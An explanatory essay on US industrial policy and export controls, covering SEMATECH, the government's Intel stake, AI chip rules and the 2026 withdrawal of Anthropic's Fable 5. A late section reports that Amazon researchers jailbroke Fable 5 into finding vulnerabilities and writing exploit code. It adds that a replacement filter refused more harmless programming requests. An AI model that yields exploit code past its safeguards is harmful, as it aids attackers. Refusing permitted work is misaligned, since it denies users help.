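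By then the military no longer bought enough chips to sustain the industry, as it had in the early 1960s. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the secretary of defense, argued in February 1987 that the military still needed a strong commercial chip industry. American forces relied on better weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers, and those weapons relied on advanced chips. Companies could stay at the front of chipmaking only by selling in large volumes, which meant selling to civilians. If Japanese companies took those customers, the Pentagon would soon have to buy its best chips abroad.

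The weakest part of this argument was its emphasis on memory chips. Many people in the industry believed that a company had to make them to learn how to make other chips well. Intel's later success with microprocessors, the chips that run programs, suggests that they were wrong.

Alarm grew in October 1986, when the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild, which had helped pioneer the integrated circuit. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, so the sale would not have ended American ownership. The government had no clear legal power to stop the sale. Congress provided that power in 1988 by letting the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

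The government had already tried trade policy. In a September 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost. In a side letter, it recognized the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win a fifth of the Japanese market within five years. President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement, and in April 1987 he put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Memory chip prices rose over the next two years. That hurt American computer makers, and few American companies still made enough of the chips to benefit.

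### How SEMATECH worked

Fourteen companies that together had more than 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity founded SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988. They were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. A 1984 law had made such cooperation less risky by partly exempting registered research consortia from antitrust law.

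In December 1987 Congress authorized the Defense Department to contribute to SEMATECH, and officials expected to provide $100 million a year for five years. The member companies had to contribute at least as much. Each paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. By the end of 1991 the members had contributed $393 million and the Defense Department $370 million. The government also indirectly covered some of the companies' share, because five of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had charged some of their dues or staff costs to government contracts as overhead. The amounts they could identify were small, the largest being about $2.4 million over five years.

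Members also sent engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, usually for two years. These engineers made up almost 60 percent of its technical staff. The companies chose the research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which managed the government's contribution, attended board meetings, but Congress had limited the Pentagon's power to change the program. Congress had also created an advisory council to oversee the government's role, but the council still had no members in November 1989, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989).

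SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, so it never competed with its own members. It had three main rules on sharing, according to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*:

- Only American-owned companies could join. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese company with operations in the United States. Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi, but Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, name NEC.
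- Members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's findings for two years. After that, other American companies could license them for a nominal fee.
- Suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year.

The last rule hurt the equipment suppliers, which needed customers worldwide. Japan alone bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991. That year SEMATECH relaxed the rule to let suppliers sell to anyone, including members' Japanese competitors, as long as members could order and receive new machines first.

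DARPA told GAO that it mainly wanted a stronger American manufacturing base, since SEMATECH's members supplied about 70 percent of the chips in defense systems. Direct benefits to the military were a secondary aim, but the NSA, which had its own chip factory, got 35 technical reports and some of the first machines from one project.

### From making chips to helping suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget on its own work, much of it at a factory in Austin where members would develop better ways of making chips. It promised to put the United States back in the lead by the end of 1992. But the members competed in many of the same markets, and Mowery writes that they never shared their sensitive manufacturing know-how as planned.

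In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that the suppliers would not survive without help, so it moved money from its own factory to contracts with them. These contracts made up most of its outside research, which took about 48 percent of its budget in 1991. The change also meant selling some equipment at a loss, including a memory-chip tester that SEMATECH bought for $500,000 in May 1989 and sold two years later for $105,000.

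GAO's follow-up report, *Federal Research* (September 1992), blamed poor planning for the late start. A proper study of the suppliers in 1987 would have shown how quickly they were losing customers. SEMATECH's officials replied that a consortium had to be free to change its plans. That is fair, but they could have studied the suppliers before building a complete production line.

Some of SEMATECH's most useful work cost little. The Silicon Valley Group, an equipment maker, was trying to develop 28 subsystems for one machine at once because customers had asked for different changes. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, the first ten became the standard version, and the company saved nine months. Members also agreed on common ways to test equipment and calculate what it cost to run, standards that no single chipmaker could have imposed on the suppliers.

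SEMATECH's largest project, in lithography, did less well. It spent $145 million, mostly with two American companies that made steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. Japanese companies had more than 80 percent of this market by 1991. GAO reported in 1992 that the two companies' new steppers had closed the technical gap. But SEMATECH's members did not reliably buy the equipment they had helped to develop, and in 1993 the owner of GCA, one of the two stepper companies, shut it down. Like American chipmakers in the 1960s, the suppliers needed orders as well as research money.

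LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They had joined to develop better manufacturing processes and objected to paying equipment companies instead. An earlier plan for closer cooperation between rivals had failed before it began. In 1989 seven companies, including IBM and Intel, proposed U.S. Memories, a joint venture to manufacture memory chips, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest in it or promise to buy its chips.

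### The companies that stayed out

Smaller chipmakers complained that SEMATECH used public money to help their largest competitors. The dues also took a larger share of their revenue. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2 percent, while one with $3 billion paid half a percent. A company that joined late also owed dues for the years it had missed. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin.

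GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside SEMATECH. Most said their companies were too small to afford the minimum dues, and in general the companies had benefited only slightly, if at all. Yet five of the ten executives thought the consortium was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive.

SEMATECH's rules were meant to prevent free riding, since companies would have little reason to pay for membership if outsiders got the same benefits. But taxpayers were covering half the cost, which made it harder to justify keeping the results from other American companies. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership. Four of the ten executives said that information about the research, or access to seminars and technical papers, would help them most.

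### The effect on research spending

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Members might spend more, because they had committed themselves to research that would help the whole industry and that each would otherwise have left to someone else. Or they might spend less, because they no longer duplicated one another's work. If 14 companies each plan to spend $1 million testing the same machine but share a single test instead, their combined spending falls by $13 million and they learn just as much.

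The study covered 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members. It compared research spending as a share of sales for members and nonmembers before and after 1988, adjusting for each company's usual spending, its previous year's spending, its age and industry-wide conditions. Membership appeared to reduce research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or roughly $300 million a year based on the sampled members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion.

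That figure includes the members' dues. If it is right, SEMATECH saved its members much more each year than the government put in. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mainly prevented duplication. They saw no case for a subsidy on those grounds, since companies that can save so much by cooperating have good reason to pay for the cooperation themselves.

Flamm and Wang found serious errors when they rechecked the study. The published results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. One estimate, a drop of 1.04 percentage points, should have been close to zero. They confirmed another estimate, a drop of 1.53 points, which gave more weight to large companies. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the margins of error remained very wide. They thought SEMATECH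 had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

They also rejected the argument about subsidies. Suppose two companies must each do the same $60 million of basic work before starting their own $30 million projects, which would each bring in $80 million. Working separately, each would lose $10 million, so neither would start. If they split the cost of the basic work, each would spend $60 million in total and make a $20 million profit, so sharing would lead to research that would not otherwise have happened. A fall in total spending therefore cannot show whether the public money was well spent.

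### What brought the industry back

American companies did become better at making chips. The table gives the share of chips that passed testing, as estimated by the research firm VLSI Research.

| Year | United States | Japan | Japanese lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 55% | 45% | −10 |
| 1986 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| 1987 | 60% | 79% | 19 |
| 1989 | 74% | 85% | 11 |
| 1991 | 84% | 93% | 9 |

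VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap. But the American figure rose 14 points between 1987 and 1989, when SEMATECH was still building and equipping its factory. The companies must have made much of this improvement themselves.

American chipmakers' share of the world market also stopped falling, rising from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991. GAO said it was "not clear" how much of the turnaround was due to SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow list other explanations: the dollar had fallen, making American chips cheaper abroad; the trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition; and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, in which American companies were strong. Mowery adds that Japanese chipmakers had problems of their own, while new South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers bought a good deal of American equipment.

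The timing favors these explanations, since American chipmakers' profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH had produced much. SEMATECH probably did more for equipment suppliers than for chipmakers. Motorola, for example, had expected to buy most of the equipment for a new factory from foreign companies but ended up planning to buy almost 80 percent of it from American ones. But SEMATECH's record with suppliers was mixed. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) reported that two projects with its main American suppliers were behind schedule.

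Members' opinions of SEMATECH were moderately favorable. Six told GAO in 1992 that they were at least breaking even on their contributions. Two more had done so for the first time in 1991, two were disappointed, and three gave no overall answer.

The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that, according to Flamm and Wang, its members contributed more after federal funding ended. Nobody had decided in 1987 what would justify ending the subsidy, and Congress continued it after the first five years. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the money, and the funding ended in fiscal 1996. It then began to admit foreign companies. The larger contributions show that members found the work worth paying for. They also suggest that the members could have managed without the subsidy by then, though perhaps not in 1987, when, as DARPA later recalled, many experts expected a consortium of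 rivals to fail.

### From CHIPS Act grants to a stake in Intel

By the 2020s the United States depended mainly on Taiwan, which China claims, for the most advanced chips. The CHIPS and Science Act, enacted in August 2022, provided $39 billion in subsidies for building and expanding chip factories in the United States, along with a 25 percent tax credit. This was a much larger rescue than SEMATECH, and most of the money went to individual companies for factories.

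The act also paid for a research consortium closer to SEMATECH's model, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. President Joe Biden's administration committed up to $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new nonprofit that was to run the center. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the money back, arguing that Biden's officials had set up Natcast illegally.

The same month, the government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. Intel had fallen behind its Taiwanese competitor TSMC but was the only American company that both developed and made the most advanced processors in the United States. Only a couple of weeks before the deal, President Donald Trump had depicted Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as unfit for the job (Price and Liedtke 2025).

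Intel announced these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shares | The government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, which was below the market price. |
| Payment | The $8.9 billion came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. |
| Control | The government has no board seat or special right to information. It must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. |
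| Warrant | For five years, if Intel's share of its foundry (chip manufacturing) business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. |
| Earlier grants | Intel no longer has to share profits on the $2.2 billion it had already received, and the government gave up its right to reclaim the money. |

Intel thus got very little new money. It gave up shares for grants it had already won, but was also freed from some of their conditions. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, because the government could then buy more stock cheaply, which would reduce the value of other shareholders' holdings. The government has no board seat and little formal say in how Intel is run, but Intel needs export licenses and defense contracts, so it may well listen to the government anyway.

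An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) recounts WIRED's November 2026 report on documents from the case, which indicate that Commerce told Intel the deal was not negotiable. Commerce controlled billions of dollars that Intel was counting on for its factories, so Intel was in a poor position to refuse. A judge was due to hear the case on December 10. Intel had warned investors from the start that a court or Congress might find the deal unauthorized.

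The government's stake in Intel has been very profitable on paper. It was worth about $61 billion when Intel's share price peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, which is still well over twice what the government paid (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). But the share price does not show whether the military has a safer supply of chips, which was the reason for the grants.

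SEMATECH's members led the work, matched the public money and could leave with two years' notice. The Intel deal concentrates the government's money in one company and gives officials a financial interest in that company's success against American rivals. The announced terms give no date or condition for selling the shares. GAO had raised the same problem with SEMATECH's subsidy in 1992, but Congress can stop an annual grant more easily than the government can sell its tenth of Intel.

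### What an AI consortium would need

An AI version of SEMATECH would have to work on something that every developer needs but none sells. For chipmakers, this turned out to be manufacturing equipment. AI companies could share tests for dangerous abilities, ways to protect model weights from theft, or standards for connecting models to other software. They would be much less willing to share training methods, just as chipmakers kept their manufacturing processes to themselves.

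An AI consortium modeled on SEMATECH would need a problem that private money does not solve. SEMATECH's equipment suppliers were often small companies that could not afford the improvements their customers wanted. The leading AI companies can raise enormous sums, so a general subsidy would be hard to defend. Security would be a better use of public money. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the whole country may suffer, but the developer will probably budget only for its own losses. The case for publicly funding shared tests is weaker, because companies would save money by not writing the same tests separately. For those tests, the government could contribute classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers instead of money.

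Open-weight models may be another gap, since a company earns little directly from a model it gives away. In 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project, a campaign for more investment in American open models, because he thought Chinese developers had taken the lead. His argument resembles the Defense Science Board's in 1987, but it is weaker in that the Pentagon can still buy excellent closed models from American companies, whereas the board feared the Pentagon would have no good American source of chips.

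Several organizations already do part of what SEMATECH did:

- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. It is an industry body and does not depend on matching government funds.
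- In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software, set up the Agentic AI Foundation with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. It maintains common standards for AI agents, much as SEMATECH did for factory equipment.
- The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, brings AI companies together with the Energy Department's laboratories. Its purpose is to speed up scientific research, and it is a government program, so the companies do not run it as SEMATECH's members did.

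The existence of the two industry groups suggests that AI companies will cooperate on safety and standards without a subsidy. If the government did pay for joint work on security, small developers would gain the most, because they face some of the same thieves as large ones but have much smaller budgets. SEMATECH's minimum dues would have kept such small companies out.

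## Export controls, from supercomputers to AI models

While the government helped pay for SEMATECH, it also stopped American companies from selling some of their best products abroad. Export controls cost taxpayers little because companies bear most of the cost in lost sales. They have worked best on products that few countries can make and nobody can easily copy. The largest computers of the 1960s fit that description fairly well, but encryption software never did. AI models fit it only while their developers keep the weights secret.

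### How a control works

The State Department controls weapons through the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls dual-use products through a separate list, which works in five steps:

1. Officials give each kind of product an entry on the list. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the code 3A090.
2. Most entries have a technical threshold. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A data center chip generally needs a license for restricted countries at 4,800.
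3. The exporter applies for a license. Depending on the product and the destination, officials may start with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or no presumption.
4. The exporter has to check who will use the product and for what. Commerce publishes a list of foreign companies that need special permission, and its officials sometimes visit buyers.
5. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay $1 million for each violation. Commerce can also stop a company from exporting at all.

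Commerce can also bypass the list by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before they sent one to Anthropic.

The deemed-export rule applies the same controls to know-how inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, the law can count that as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency," according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A Chinese engineer on a work visa may therefore need a license to study a controlled design in California, but not after she becomes a permanent resident.

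Arms-export law has a similar rule. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, partly because he had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Published information is exempt from the deemed-export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the controls, also said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, since it may reveal nothing about the underlying technology. Both limits mattered when the government tried to control AI models.

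### Computers and CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members agreed on common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Without such an agreement, a buyer who could not get a computer from IBM might have bought one from a British or Japanese company.

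Each government still had to police its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987.

Computers were especially hard to control because they improved so quickly. CoCom relaxed its rules for simple personal computers in 1984. In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted export controls on a common type of desktop computer over the Pentagon's objections, after his department found that Eastern bloc buyers could get similar machines elsewhere.

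CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over one another's sales. The United States kept its own computer thresholds, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the most powerful computer that exporters could sell without a license to civilian buyers in a middle group of countries, which included China, Russia and India.

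| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary business machines kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised that export rules treated its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer.

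A limit on individual machines also did not cover clusters. A buyer who could not get one large computer could link many small ones, which worked just as well for some tasks. Partly for this reason, GAO, Congress's auditors, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective.

The controls probably did some harm to Soviet computing, but Soviet industry had many other problems. Its engineers got around part of the restriction by copying IBM's System/360. The controls also hurt American companies in markets that had nothing to do with the Cold War. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the economy had lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of the controls, mostly through reduced sales to friendly countries. The estimate was rough, but the mechanism is plausible, because a West German manufacturer who expected delays over an American license could buy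 from someone else.

### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the Munitions List covered most strong encryption software. Companies could get quick approval to export a product only if they weakened its encryption, and from 1992 the usual limit was a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, all of which the machine Diffie and Hellman described in 1977 could have tried in about a second.

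Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the encryption on a message from the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. This gave foreign customers good reason to look for another supplier. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

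The controls also conflicted with free speech. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan back into a computer. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that source code could be protected speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to reconsider the case.

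In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export ordinary encryption products with keys of any length after a review. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the controls had failed because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost. That is true of determined users, who could always get PGP, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for them the rules delayed strong protection for years. American intelligence agencies probably benefited from the delay.

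The weak versions also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys. An attacker could make some modern browsers use those keys, which left Americans vulnerable as well as foreigners.

### Commercial satellites

Satellites proved no easier to control, although each one is large and expensive and has a known owner. In 1996 President Bill Clinton finished moving communications satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. The same year, a Chinese rocket crashed with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, helped investigate the failure. A House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that they had given China advice useful for missiles, and Congress put satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List in March 1999. Loral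 later agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges over the episode. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

Foreign buyers now needed State Department approval even for detailed technical discussions. A European satellite with just one American part could also fall under American rules. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space responded by selling satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

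According to the Aerospace Industries Association, American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Critics of the controls often quote this decline, but the figures start four years before the rules changed. European manufacturers had also merged and improved, and demand fell sharply after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. The market was small, so in a year with 20 orders for large satellites, each order would account for five percentage points of market share.

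American space companies gave a more modest estimate in a survey, saying export controls cost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The companies had an interest in blaming the rules, but manufacturers did design satellites to avoid American parts, so some of the loss was real, though the controls may not have caused the whole decline. Congress let the president loosen the controls in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, although sales to China remained prohibited.

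### AI chips since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The first threshold combined a chip's processing performance with how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. A year later, the bureau dropped the connection speed criterion and added a measure of performance per unit area of silicon (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

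Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Computer makers in the 1990s had passed the thresholds by improving their products, but Nvidia was designing products to stay below them. Precise thresholds make that possible, but companies would find it harder to know what they can sell if the thresholds were vague.

In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration tried to extend export controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited chip exports and, for the first time, put model weights on the control list. The control on weights applied only to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, while most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that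 it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The new administration's approach to China changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a license to sell even the H20 there. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licenses. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang was campaigning for looser rules, but his complaint illustrates how export controls can encourage the target country to build up its own suppliers.

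In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, if the government received 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the rules in January. Officials would now consider applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming denial.

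The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, most of them made in Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the 25 percent tariff among the conditions of the new policy. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is easier to defend in court than the August arrangement.

According to the Federal Register, sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

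Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the government's 25 percent share of the price makes the policy harder to trust. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, the payment does not reduce the danger, and it gives the government a reason to approve the sale. The government's stake in Intel creates a similar conflict of interest.

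### The rules in December 2026

The earlier rules let a Chinese company that could not import a chip rent one in Malaysia, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. Commerce issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

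The main test is whether a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100 chips, to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across several linked buildings. This rule is an attempt to solve a problem that regulators had no good answer to in the 1990s, when small computers could be linked into clusters.

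The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and, for overseas subsidiaries, on Crowell & Moring (2026).

| What a company wants to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sell advanced AI chips to China | It needs a license. The January policy provides case-by-case review for chips of the H200's class. |
| Sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | It needs a license, as guidance in May confirmed. |
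| Sell them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | It needs a license under the November rule, except for certain sales to American-owned companies. |
| Supply chips to a data center that will serve Chinese companies | It needs a license above 12 million TPP. Data centers that already provide this service have 90 days to get one. |
| Send model weights abroad | The list has no specific entry for weights, because the November rule removed the one from January 2025. |
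| Let foreigners use a model over a network | No general rule requires a license, but Commerce claimed the power to demand one from Anthropic in June. |

Commerce added the five countries because it thought buyers there were more likely than usual to pass chips on, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. He also reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed may have gone to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and that the new rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If the chip estimate is even roughly right, the earlier controls failed to keep a large number of restricted chips out of China. Chinese laboratories may now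 train their models at home and use foreign data centers mainly to run them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of organizations for defending their computer systems.

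At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

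Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the vulnerabilities as minor and already known and complaining that the government had given only verbal evidence. After further tests, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the code in question.

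Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so other experts could try to repeat the results. If the results are correct, taking Fable 5 away did little to stop anyone from using this technique. The government may have been worried about what a better jailbreak would expose, since Mythos 5 showed how capable the underlying model was. Officials had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether this one was serious enough.

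On June 26 Lutnick allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

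Anthropic also promised the government more early access to important models, dedicated staff, computing power for tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It had offered some of this before June, but now it was negotiating while its best products were off the market.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a license when an export might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

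The second provision fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own staff. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it against all foreigners, regardless of country or purpose. The first provision is broader, but Commerce still had to show that using a model counted as an export.

That is difficult because Fable users never receive the model's weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was generally not an export if they did not receive the code or controlled technology. Many cloud companies had built their businesses on that advice.

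The government had two possible replies:

- A foreign developer could use a large number of answers to train a model of its own, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.
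- Some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build a hacking tool. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole, and most people were asking them about something else.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce clear power over remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have that power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to settle doubt about existing law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

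The November chip rule has a stronger legal basis. It attaches a condition to the sale or transfer of a physical chip, so Commerce does not have to treat each use of the chip as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the bureau has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it. The order against Anthropic could not rely on a similar physical sale.

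### Whether this amounts to licensing

Trump's executive order of June 2 explicitly ruled out mandatory licenses for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make a company withdraw a new model. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to release the model more widely.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Officials decided who could use a model and when it could be released to the public, and other companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument. In early August the administration reportedly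 finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it.

The administration can reply that OpenAI agreed to the delay, that most models have faced no restriction, and that the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. But a company can hardly treat a request as optional if it may lose every customer at once by refusing. AI developers also have less protection than companies under an ordinary licensing system. They have no clear way to appeal and no published test to meet, such as the license threshold a chipmaker can look up.

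The lack of rules also makes favoritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking capabilities. OpenAI's experience two weeks later weakens the suspicion that officials were only punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI never had to withdraw a model that people were already using.

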